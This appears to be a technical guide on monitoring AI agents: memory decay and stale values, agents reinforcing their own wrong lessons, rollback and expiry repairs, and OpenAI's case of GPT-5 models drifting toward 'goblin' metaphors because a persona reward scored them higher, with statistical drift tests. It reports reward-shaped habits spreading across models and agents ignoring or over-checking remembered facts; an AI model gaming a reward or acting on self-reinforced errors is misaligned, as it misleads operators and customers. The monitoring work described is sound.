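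Suppose the refund agent wrongly notes that a customer prefers store credit. In the next session it issues store credit, the customer doesn't object, and the agent notes that the customer accepted it. The agent's memory now holds two entries that seem to confirm each other, although both come from one mistake. *KEEPER* (2026) calls the survival of a wrong claim through repeated rewriting "self-consistency bias". When *MemDoctor* (2026) deliberately distorted values in an agent's memory, 80% of the distortions remained at the end of the dialogue.

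### Four kinds of ageing

An agent's reliability can decline as its memory grows and changes, even if the model stays the same. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, call this ageing and distinguish four kinds:

| Kind | What happens | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Writing or rewriting the memory drops a detail | Share of planted facts missing from memory at the end |
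| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy on facts that are still in memory |
| Revision | A value changes and the agent uses an old version | Share of changed values answered with an old version |
| Maintenance | Work on the memory, such as replacing the model that writes it, removes knowledge | Extra share of facts lost, compared with a run without the replacement |

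Codex's repeated summaries and Claude Code's erased reasoning caused similar losses within single sessions, but a loss from long-term memory affects every later session too.

The test simulates 50 sessions between a user and an assistant, about 122,000 tokens. In the first eight sessions, a generator puts facts into ordinary conversation. For example, a user who wants to reserve a study room mentions that their library membership number is 46912. In later sessions, the user mentions an uncle's number and a cousin's, which the assistant could confuse with the user's own. Other facts, such as the user's current coworking space, change many times.

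At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the software freezes the memory and asks about the facts. A program grades the answers against a key, so the scores don't depend on a judge model that could drift. Each main result covers 18 simulated histories with eight sampled facts each, or 144 facts. To check that the questions were fair, the researchers gave a strong model the entire history, and it answered 99% of the questions correctly.

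Here are the losses for five of the ten memory systems, with GPT-6 Luna both writing the memory and answering the questions:

| Memory system | How it works | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Stores every exchange and searches them | 0% | 37% | 54% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Extracts facts, then adds, updates or deletes entries | 8% | 18% | 35% | 1% |
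| Self-managed | The model edits a notebook that it reads in full | 9% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Consolidating | Keeps the latest session and folds older ones into a summary | 97% | 17% | 4% | −1% |
| SimpleMem | Extracts short entries and plans its searches | 0% | 11% | 9% | 0% |

Naive RAG keeps every fact, but it answers more than half of the questions about changed values with an old value. The consolidating system almost always gives the latest value but loses nearly every fact the user stated only once. A team that tested only updates would think it was the best of these systems. Its interference figure means little because so few facts were left to test at the end.

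No system is best on all four measures, as Zhu and colleagues conclude, but SimpleMem comes close with newer models. With Claude Haiku 5.5, its losses were 0%, 4%, 6% and 0%. It cost more to run than Naive RAG, at $8.50 against $1.30 for the GPT-6 Luna test.

### Slow decay and sudden loss

An agent's memory can fail both gradually and all at once. In one example, a user mentioned in session 4 that they were loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence and never brought it up again. One system rewrote its whole memory as a summary after each session. As the summary grew from 340 words to 1,255, the line about the brand moved from 40% of the way through to 93%. Between sessions 31 and 35, each new summary exceeded the word limit, so the software cut off the end, and the line about the brand was lost.

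When the older model GPT-4o mini wrote the notebook, the agent lost the same fact in a different way. The model first recorded VelvetEssence as a store instead of a brand. From session 12, the agent named a neighbour's favourite brand when asked, although the original note was still there. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 of the 91 notes. By the end, the agent confidently named a brand that the user's old roommate liked.

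Replacing the model that writes the memory can also cause a sudden loss of stored facts, even if the replacement is newer. When Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 as the writer of a Consolidating memory at session 30, the share of stored facts that survived was 64 percentage points lower than in a run without the upgrade. The same model read the memory and answered the questions in both runs. Systems that kept every exchange lost nothing when the writing model was replaced.

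Some of the other maintenance figures are much less certain. A summary built by GPT-6 Luna lost 24 points when GPT-4o mini took over, but the standard deviation across the 18 histories was 50 points, which gives a standard error of about 12. A team planning an upgrade should first run the new model on copies of its own memory stores.

Questions about a fact's history are hard even when no information has been lost. Given the full record, GPT-6 Luna counted the versions of a fact correctly 92% of the time when there were six, but only 6% of the time when there were 30. It still named the current version 83% of the time. If a shop needs to know how many times a customer has changed address, a program should keep count.

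### Finding the stage that failed

A wrong answer can come from writing, retrieval or use of the memory, and each needs a different repair. To find out which stage failed, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions:

1. The agent works normally, with its own memory and its own search. Its accuracy is A₁.
2. A perfect search replaces the agent's own. It returns every stored entry that contains the right value or a competing one, without saying which is right. Accuracy is A₂.
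3. The agent receives the original parts of the conversation that state those values, so neither its writing nor its search matters. Accuracy is A₃.

The losses are then

retrieval = A₂ − A₁, writing = A₃ − A₂, use = 1 − A₃.

Suppose the refund agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in normal operation, 82 with perfect search of its memory, and 96 when given the original evidence. Then retrieval caused 12 of the 30 errors, writing the memories caused 14, and using the evidence caused 4.

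Two of the systems in the next table, the notebook and the Consolidating summary, put the whole memory in the prompt, so they have no search to replace. For them, an error counts as a writing error if the fact is missing from memory, and as a retrieval error if the model overlooked a fact that was there. The table splits up the questions about facts at session 50, with GPT-6 Luna. It combines accuracies, missing facts and use errors that the researchers reported separately, so the split could be off by a few points.

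| | Naive RAG | Self-managed | Consolidating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 87% | 2% |
| Lost in writing | 0% | 9% | 95% |
| Lost in retrieval | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| Lost in use | 2% | 3% | 3% |

Naive RAG needs better search, while Consolidating needs to keep more information. A stronger model helps only with the stages it performs. Across five models, accuracy at session 50 ranged from 44% to 69% with Naive RAG and from 18% to 92% with the notebook. The notebook's range was wider because the model also decides what to write down.

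The same wrong answer can have different causes in different systems. In one simulated history, the user's budget app works with a bank called ZephyrBank, and someone else's app works with StarlingBank. When asked which bank the user's app works with, six of seven systems answered StarlingBank. Perfect search corrected three of them, and the other three systems answered correctly only when given the original conversation.

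Mem0 was one of the systems that needed the original. It had stored a note that the user asked where ZephyrBank is based, but nothing that connected the bank to the app. The compression measure only checks whether a word such as "ZephyrBank" is in the store, so it would count this fact as kept and can understate what a system has lost.

The use errors are also minimum figures, because the third condition provides clean evidence. Mixing that evidence into the text Mem0 had retrieved raised its use error from 2% to 20%.

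This diagnosis requires known answers and the original conversations, so an operator can run it on planted facts or human-reviewed cases if the transcripts are available. Asking the agent to diagnose itself is easier but less reliable. In *MemDoctor*, a model was told its answer was wrong and had up to five rounds to find the stage at fault. It found the right stage in 67% of 247 failures. When a distorted memory caused the failure, the model mostly picked the answering stage instead, because the stored record appeared to support the answer.

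### How a bad lesson produces more bad lessons

Some agents also write general lessons after each task, such as which tool to try first. A lesson can be wrong even if the agent made no mistake. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 256 invented tasks. Each task had one tool that had worked 80–93% of the time and another that had worked 50–70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance, and a model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then saw the lesson, the previous result and both tools' full records, and chose a tool for the next run.

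Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs with the lesson and in 0.4% with an irrelevant memory. The lesson raised this rate by about 18 percentage points when the record had no information on whether failures were independent, and by 4 points when they were recorded as independent. Without that information, avoiding a tool that has just failed is not clearly a mistake, since the fault might still be there.

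Six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, were clearly susceptible. The effect was small or absent in the three Claude models and the two GPT models. Changing the instruction for writing lessons also helped. Three sentences that told the writer to judge a decision by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the 11.6% figure to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that allowed the writer to conclude that nothing needed to change reduced it to 3.1%.

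Nakayashiki tested one lesson that a model read once. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) consider what happens over many rounds. Suppose the payment service fails once and the refund agent writes a lesson to offer store credit first. Later sessions follow the lesson, so their traces show cases closed with store credit. When the agent next looks through its traces for lessons, it may conclude again that store credit works best. Deleting the first lesson would leave the traces and the new lesson in place. The researchers call this error reproduction.

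Their alternative is to store only the record of each attempt and its outcome. Before a new task, the agent retrieves similar attempts and can write itself temporary guidance, which the software deletes afterwards. They compared this with a version that kept the guidance for later tasks. After ten rounds of 50 training tasks, they measured success on new tasks, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept | Difference |
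|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Simulated household | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | Online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Simulated household | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 points |

Without any memory, Llama completed 29.3% of the household tasks, so keeping its guidance left it no better off than having no memory.

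The comparison shows that keeping guidance hurt these agents, but not that old errors led to new ones. A wrong lesson can do the same damage if the agent keeps retrieving it. Discarding guidance also doesn't fully prevent old errors from causing new ones, since the traces of misguided attempts remain.

The evidence that bad lessons produce more bad lessons comes from an audit of the stored lessons. The researchers flagged a lesson if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons drawn from attempts that used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged too, by as much as 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could cause both flags, and the paper doesn't give the number of lessons in each group. A direct test would plant a wrong lesson, delete it after a few rounds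 and count how often the agent writes it again, compared with an agent that never had it.

Correct lessons can help a lot. In a separate test on 30 tasks, Qwen succeeded 23% of the time with no lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. The difference between wrong lessons and none is about one task, which is too small to show that wrong lessons hurt. Screening lessons doesn't fully solve the problem. When GPT-5.5 screened new lessons for the shopping tasks, the success rate of an agent that stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the same screened lessons to the agent that discarded its guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

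### Memories that agents ignore or should have forgotten

An agent can retrieve the right memory and still not act on it. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested agents on tasks where a fact, such as an agreed refund amount, changes between sessions. The agent succeeds only if it uses the latest value in a tool call. With embedding search, the retrieved memories included the right value in 55 episodes, and GPT-4.1 mini acted on it in 30 of them.

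If the episodes were independent, 30 out of 55 would be compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 67%. The result covers only one small model and facts that had changed, so it doesn't show how often agents in general ignore what they remember. The program that searched the tool calls for each value also missed some uses. When a person checked 100 episodes, their judgment differed from the program's result in seven, and in all seven the person judged that the agent had used the value.

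In many of these failures, too, the agent had to choose between conflicting memories. The search often returned the old amount and the new one without dates, and the agent sometimes picked the old one or asked the user. Systems that overwrite old values did better. On the changed facts, success was 35–70% with embedding search, depending on the type of task, and 70–100% with a summary that a model rewrote after every session. These histories lasted only four to six sessions, so the summaries had little to leave out, which may explain why they didn't show the heavy losses seen in Zhu and colleagues' test.

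Sometimes an agent has a good reason not to act on a memory. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the tasks with changed refund amounts, even when given the full transcripts. It quoted the right amounts but asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for a change was its own earlier messages to the customer. A shop might well want that check. Someone should read a sample of the sessions before treating a low rate of use as a fault.

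Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, examined 25 errors on each of three tasks, made by the memory agent that did best on that task. Outdated memory caused 16 of the 25 errors on the recommendation task. For example, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent suggested a historical biography.

With only 25 errors sampled, the true share of that agent's recommendation errors caused by outdated memory could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. The sample doesn't measure how often outdated memory spoils a recommendation, because the researchers sampled only errors. In the other tasks, incomplete retrieval caused 18 of the 25 sampled errors in recalling information and all 25 in reasoning about it.

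To measure the use of outdated memories, Uddin and colleagues score each answer as

max(0, P − λ(1 − F)).

P is the share of required facts that the answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of all checked facts that are outdated. If an answer includes all four required facts but also one of two outdated ones, its score is 1 − ⅓ × ½ = 0.83, while its ordinary recall score would be 1. The average penalty for the six memory agents rose from 18.2 points with one week of history to 29.5 with three months, out of a possible 300 points for the three tasks combined.

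### Monitoring a memory store

Planted facts give the best signal. A team can create test customers, have each mention some facts in ordinary conversations, and ask the agent about those facts weeks later. Some facts should never change, some should change several times, and some should be easy to confuse with another, such as a customer's address and a relative's. The team should run these tests on a copy of the memory, because answering the questions could add new entries.

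Some of the questions should be tasks that depend on a remembered value, such as "send the replacement to my office". Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when a request needed such a value without asking for it directly. Most of the wrong replies still looked complete, so customers might not notice the errors.

With about 53 planted facts, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 85% against a well-measured baseline. The team should spread the facts over many test customers, since one bad update can delete nearly everything in a single store. It should compare the results with a fixed baseline, measured soon after the conversations that stated the facts. A weekly run is enough to detect slow decay, but the team should also run the check immediately after any change to the model, instructions or size limit that governs memory writing.

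Planted facts also give a staleness rate, the share of changed facts for which the agent gives an old value. Counting contradictions doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it can be done in real customers' memory stores. If entries have named fields, a program can count, for example, the customers with two different current delivery addresses. Finding contradictions in free text takes a judge model, because embeddings place contradictory statements close together.

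For live sessions, the team can track the share of retrieved memories whose values appear in the agent's tool calls. If this share falls, the search may be returning irrelevant entries or the agent may be ignoring good ones. The share will never be 100%, because a memory that correctly stops the agent from acting leaves no value in a tool call.

The number of entries per customer is easy to record, and a chart of it would have immediately shown the notebook's fall from 91 notes to five. Relating the size of a memory store to success is harder, because customers with large stores have been with the shop longer and may bring more complicated problems. Running the same questions on earlier and later copies of one customer's store avoids comparing different customers, as long as the facts in question haven't changed.

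### Replaying a decision without one memory

A team can test whether a memory changed an agent's decision by replaying the decision with that memory altered. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs two copies of the agent from the saved state just before an action. One copy keeps all its retrieved memories unchanged. In the other, a language model has rewritten one memory to remove the suspect instruction while keeping its harmless facts. Both copies use the same tools, settings and random seed. The method compares their next actions and final results, repeats the comparison three times and takes the majority verdict.

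With four retrieved memories, repeating the test three times takes three normal continuations and 12 altered ones. This would be too slow while a customer waits, so Pan and colleagues run the replays offline. A shop could use simulated tools to replay sessions that led to complaints, along with a small random sample of other sessions.

A simpler alternative is to replace the memory with an irrelevant one in the same format, as Nakayashiki did. This separates the effect of the memory's content from the effect of having any memory in the prompt.

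Testing memories by removing them one at a time can miss the effect of a lesson that the agent has written more than once. If two entries recommend store credit, removing either leaves the other, and the decision stays the same. The team should group entries that give the same advice and test them by removing the whole group at once.

### What each repair loses

Overwriting an old value prevents the agent from using it again, but if the new value is wrong, the correct one is lost. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) keeps replaced values in the store with their source and status, and normally shows the agent only the current one. Using this information to remove superseded passages from what the agent reads cut stale answers from 19.4% to 10.9%. But the store keeps growing, and it retains personal data that the customer may think is gone, so a request to delete an address has to remove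 the old versions too.

Rollback returns the memory to an earlier state. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write, so an operator can restore any earlier version. This takes a lot of storage. If the memory starts empty and each of 1,000 writes adds one entry, the snapshots together hold 500,500 entries.

The bigger loss from restoring a snapshot is everything the agent has learned since it was taken. Suppose the refund agent wrote a wrong lesson on March 3 and someone notices it on June 1. Restoring the March 2 snapshot removes the lesson and everything derived from it, but also erases three months of correct address changes. Reverting only the bad entry preserves those changes but leaves in place any later lessons that repeat the mistake.

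With a record of which memories the agent retrieved in each session, the team can make a repair between these two. They can trace the bad lesson to the sessions where the agent retrieved it, and then to the lessons the agent drew from those sessions. This will flag too many entries, because an agent may retrieve a lesson without following it, so a person or a judge model should check the flagged entries before anyone deletes them. The agent should also stop drawing new lessons from the affected traces.

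Expiry removes entries after a set time, which limits how long an unnoticed error can last. It also removes facts that a customer stated once and expects the agent to remember, such as an allergy. Different entries therefore need different lifetimes. A delivery address can stay until the customer changes it, while a lesson about a tool should expire when the tool gets a new version. If the system renews entries that the agent uses often, a wrong lesson can remain in memory because the agent keeps using it, so only new evidence from outside the agent should renew an entry.

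None of these repairs reverses what the agent has already done. Su and colleagues restore the memory but don't try to undo effects on outside services. If the wrong lesson led the agent to issue store credit to 40 customers who wanted their money back, the shop still has to find and refund them. It can find them only if each trace records which memories the agent retrieved.

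## Creature words in GPT-5 models: a slow change in language

In November 2025, ChatGPT started to mention goblins more often, mostly in metaphors. The mentions increased over several versions of the GPT-5 models before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, traces the increase to a reward used in training. Later models also learned partly from earlier models' outputs, much as an agent that writes its own memory reuses its past outputs.

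The first evidence came after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that ChatGPT was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI hasn't published the absolute rates, and at the time the increase didn't look alarming. A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

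### A reward meant for one personality

This time, the engineers split the traffic by the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT. One option, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to be a playful and wise mentor. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it. If the model had picked up the habit from the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

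Nerdy's instructions could explain some whimsy, but not why the whimsy increased from one model to the next. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed for Nerdy scored the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher.

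The other third of the mentions came from responses without Nerdy. During training, mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. Its engineers also found many creature words in the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Earlier models had written some of these examples, so a new model could learn a habit that an earlier one had acquired from a reward. The data also contained suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, which a word count alone couldn't have shown.

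Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when such a habit spreads. They trained small open models to say "goblin" under one system prompt, then measured how much more often the word appeared under that prompt than under others. When they trained a Llama model as "a helpful assistant", it used the word in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others, a gap of 9.6 points. Training under a prompt for a playful mentor produced a gap of 61.9 points, so the habit mostly stayed with that persona.

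Earlier training may explain why this result seems to contradict what happened at OpenAI. In a test with three personas, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8 when the model had already learned the goblin habit without a system prompt. So once fine-tuning data had put creature words into ordinary answers, further rewards for the Nerdy persona could have spread them more easily. Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit with examples instead of rewards, so their results make this explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

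OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without Nerdy and still used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex's instructions to avoid goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Such an instruction hides the habit without removing it, so a team has to test some sessions without the instruction to find out whether the next model still has the habit.

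### Steps between releases, and drift with a fixed model

The goblin case combines sudden and slow drift. Each release replaced the model on a known date, but the trend appeared only across releases. OpenAI doesn't report any increase within the life of a single version. If five releases in a row each made a word 30% more common, no single increase would look dramatic, but the word would end up 3.7 times as common as before.

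The case is therefore a good warning for teams that regularly upgrade their model, but weak evidence that language drifts in a system whose model stays the same. If the weights and serving software don't change, the model's language can change only if its input does, whether that input is customers' messages or the model's instructions. The forum post *goblin mode 24 hours later* gives a small example of the effect of instructions. When asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with Codex's system prompt.

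An agent can also change its own instructions. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, describes agents built with the open-source framework OpenClaw, which store their character and a summary of their history in text files that the model reads at every activation and can edit. If a phrase the model overuses gets into the history, the model will read it again in every session and may repeat it in the next summary. This resembles the loop in OpenAI's training, but within a single agent. An operator can find the phrase by comparing old and new copies of the files. Lewis studied what such agents wrote on a social platform but didn't measure whether their wording drifted, so it's unclear how often this happens.

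A team also needs to check that its model has not changed. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that Xiaomi replaced its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 25, 2026 without changing the name. The new version was meant to repeat itself less, so a customer tracking repeated tool calls could have seen the number change that day for no visible reason.

### Why no alarm went off

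No evaluation score fell, because an answer that calls a bug a "little goblin" can still be correct, and a reviewer would have no reason to fail it. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when it had to roll back an update that made GPT-4o overly validating. Wu and colleagues note that standard evaluations and users' preference signals both missed that problem.

Counting a word is easy, but someone has to think of the word first, and reading samples of conversations is unlikely to reveal a rare one. Suppose "goblin" appeared in 1 in 10,000 responses before GPT-5.1 and 2.75 in 10,000 afterwards. Someone who reads 100 responses a month would see the word about once every eight years at the old rate and once every three years at the new one.

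A probe set can miss the habit too. *goblin mode 24 hours later* asked five GPT-5 models short questions, ten times each. When the models were asked what they would discuss in a conversation on fantasy and adventure, goblins appeared in two of 50 answers without a system prompt and in none with Codex's system prompt. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. One-word answers leave no room for metaphors, and ten repetitions are too few to reveal a rare habit. The write-up treats the results as evidence that the habit is not a side effect of training and leans towards the influence of coding personas. A commenter suspected the library fault that Fitch had found in the Codex client. OpenAI's analysis of production traffic and training data supports neither explanation.

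### Looking for a change that nobody suspects

A team that archives old replies can compare them with new ones without deciding in advance what to look for. Both sets should come from the same prompts, or at least a similar mix of requests. Otherwise the comparison may mainly detect input drift, such as an increase in questions about Halloween costumes.

The simplest comparison counts every word. If a word appears in a of the old replies and b of the new ones, and there are equally many of each, then for a rare word

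z = (b − a)/√(a + b).

With 100,000 replies from each period, the goblin rates assumed above give about 10 and 28 replies containing the word, so z is 2.9. This exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96, which would be enough to convince someone who already suspected "goblin". But testing a vocabulary of 50,000 words at that threshold could produce up to about 2,500 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of words, which raises the threshold to about 4.9. The team would then need more data to detect "goblin". With 400,000 replies from each period, the counts would be 40 and 110, and z would be 5.7.

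The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words, commonly to 5%, instead of the chance of any false alarm. This suits a list that a person will read anyway.

Researchers have used word counts to measure how much language models have changed scientific writing. Wu and colleagues cite a study of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, which estimated from excess vocabulary that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. Words such as "delve" had become unusually common. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites evidence that this overuse also comes from reinforcement learning, in that case from human feedback.

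Wu and colleagues recommend finding suspicious words in one sample and testing them in another, because chance partly determines which words look most extreme in any sample. They also recommend adjusting for reply length, because if replies become 30% longer, the share that contains any given rare word rises by about 30%.

Word counts treat "raccoon" and "pigeon" as unrelated. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead compares how often concepts appear. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal state into many features that people can often interpret. If one feature responded to whimsical creatures in general, it could detect all these words at once.

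A word can also change meaning without becoming more common, as "return" might among the shop's customers. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) looks for such changes in scientific texts by computing an embedding for each use of a word in its context and comparing the embeddings from two periods.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old replies from new ones, then test it on replies it hasn't seen. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. Its accuracy depends on how many replies contain a clue. If the only difference is that some feature appears in a share s₁ of old replies and a larger share s₂ of new ones, the best possible accuracy with equal numbers of each is

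50% + (s₂ − s₁)/2.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports that tables appeared in 0.7% of answers from one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 13.9% from a later preview. A classifier that used only the presence of a table to tell the versions apart would be right 56.6% of the time, which is about four standard errors above chance with 1,000 test replies. For the goblin rates assumed above, the best accuracy would be 50.009%, which no realistic test could distinguish from guessing.

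The classifier doesn't show what changed, so someone has to read the replies it classifies most confidently. Kempf and colleagues automated part of this work. A language model described the differences between two versions' answers to each of 1,000 prompts, software grouped similar descriptions, and a judge tested the resulting hypotheses on 500 further prompts. They found the undocumented tables this way. But the method missed the difference between a model trained to assume that its user was female and the original, because the assumption rarely showed in the answers. They still consider manual checks essential for important findings. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which looks for differences inside the models, also describes its method as a first step that needs validation.

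Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole sets of embeddings without training a classifier. It needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two embeddings are, such as

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²),

where γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The score is 1 for identical embeddings and near 0 for distant ones. With X for old replies and Y for new ones,

MMD² = average k(X, X′) + average k(Y, Y′) − 2 × average k(X, Y).

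MMD is like the energy distance that the Stability Monitor uses for model APIs, but it uses similarities instead of distances. Comparing only average embeddings can miss a change. Suppose a single number represents each reply's tone, and all the old replies are at 0, while half the new ones are at −1 (curt) and half at +1 (gushing). The average tone is still 0, but with γ = 1, MMD² is 1 + 0.509 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.773, a large difference. As with tool shares, the team can check the result against chance by shuffling replies between the periods.

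MMD is good at detecting a slight change in many replies. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses it on incoming requests to find suspicious traffic in which each request looks plausible on its own. MMD is poor at detecting a large change in a few replies, because MMD² scales with the square of the share of replies that change. If 1% of replies change, MMD² is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if all of them changed.

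The result also depends on the embedding model, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes of such tests in general. An embedding that mostly captures the topic might place "a goblin in your code" beside "a bug in your code". MMD can also be slow because it compares every reply with every other, so twice as many replies take four times as long. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a faster test that counts how often an old reply's nearest neighbour is also old. With 1,000 replies from each period, this should happen about 500 times if nothing has changed.

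| Method | Detects | Can miss | Left for a person to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Single words that became more or less common, even rare ones | New meanings of familiar words | Whether the word fits, as most of the frogs did |
| Classifier | Combinations of clues in a fair share of replies | Rare habits | What the clues are and whether they matter |
| MMD | Slight shifts across many replies | Rare habits, and anything the embedding ignores | What changed and whether it is worse |

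Word counts are the best of the three methods for a habit like mentioning goblins. A team should expect to dismiss most of what it finds with any of them.

### Choosing between a fixed and a rolling baseline

All these comparisons need a decision about which old replies to use. Suppose the share of the refund agent's work that reviewers approve starts at 90% and falls by 0.1 percentage points a week for 40 weeks:

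| Week | Approved | Compared with four weeks earlier | Compared with launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.6% | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |
| 20 | 88.0% | −0.4 points | −2.0 points |
| 40 | 86.0% | −0.4 points | −4.0 points |

The rolling comparison never shows a drop of more than 0.4 points. Detecting a drop of that size takes about 44,000 graded cases by the formula 7.84 × p(1 − p)/d², while detecting the full four-point drop takes about 440. A team that grades 40 cases a day and pools the latest four weeks has 1,120 cases, enough to detect a drop of 2.5 points. It would probably notice the decline at around week 27 with a well-measured fixed baseline, but probably never with the rolling one. A CUSUM set to the launch rate could shorten the delay.

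A fixed baseline also flags every intended change. If the shop decides in week 10 that replies should be a third shorter, a chart of reply length will raise an alarm every week from then on. Resetting all the baselines after each release would stop the alarms but also hide a slow change like the one in goblin mentions, where each model differed only somewhat from the last. A better rule is to write down before a release which measures should change and by how much, and to adjust only those baselines.

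The adjustment also matters when a release improves the approval rate. Suppose a release in week 20 raises the rate from 88% to 91%, but the slow decline continues. By week 40 the rate is 89%, one point below the launch rate of 90%, so the improvement has hidden most of the decline. If the team had raised the baseline by the same three points, to 93%, the chart would show the full four-point loss.

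For language, the team should compare each new model with both its predecessor and the oldest version on record. The first comparison helps to find the release that caused a change, and the second shows how far the language has drifted in total. Providers retire old models, so the team needs to save a large sample of requests and replies from each model while it is still in service.

### Drift scores from example sentences

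A baseline can also consist of sentences that describe good and bad behaviour. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, uses this approach to warn coding agents about mistakes their users have already flagged. The software embeds each message from the user and compares it with two sets of example sentences, or anchors. A positive anchor might describe testing a live web page after an update, and a negative one assuming that the update worked. The score is

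drift = average similarity to the three closest positive anchors − average similarity to the three closest negative ones.

(The full formula also weights the anchors by how useful their past alerts were.) If the averages are 0.45 and 0.49, the score is −0.04. This is below the alarm threshold of −0.032, so the software adds a warning to the model's context.

Wang tested the score on 100 invented messages, half of them resembling known mistakes, and improved the method in four steps:

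| Change | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Anchors written as maxims, such as "verify before claiming done" | 0.51 |
| Anchors rewritten as descriptions of concrete actions | 0.79 |
| Three closest anchors instead of the average of all | 0.79 |
| A multilingual embedding model | 0.84 |
| Ten more negative anchors, based on messages the score had misjudged | 0.92 |

The wording of the anchors made the most difference. Anchors written as maxims don't resemble what people type to a coding agent, so they had low similarity to both good and bad messages. Using a much slower model that reads each message and anchor together improved the final result by less than 0.001. A team building such a score will therefore probably gain more from writing realistic examples than from using a better model.

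The final 0.92 is too optimistic because the last ten anchors came from errors on the same 100 messages, as Wang acknowledges. The abstract gives 0.83 for messages from real sessions, but Wang later writes that the results for that set are still to come. Warnings had little effect on what agents did. Across 120 pairs of responses from six models, the average safety score rose from 0.83 to 0.84, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the four behaviours measured, resisting invented claims about earlier agreements, improved at the 5% level, but the improvement would not be significant after correcting for the four tests.

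Nautilus Compass also scores the user's messages, so it does not measure the kind of drift seen in OpenAI's models, and its output can change while the agent behaves exactly as before. A team could apply the same formula to the agent's replies and plot the weekly average against a fixed baseline. It would have to freeze the anchors, because Wang's software adjusts them after feedback, and each adjustment could make the chart jump. Even then, the score would have missed the goblins unless someone had already written an anchor about them.
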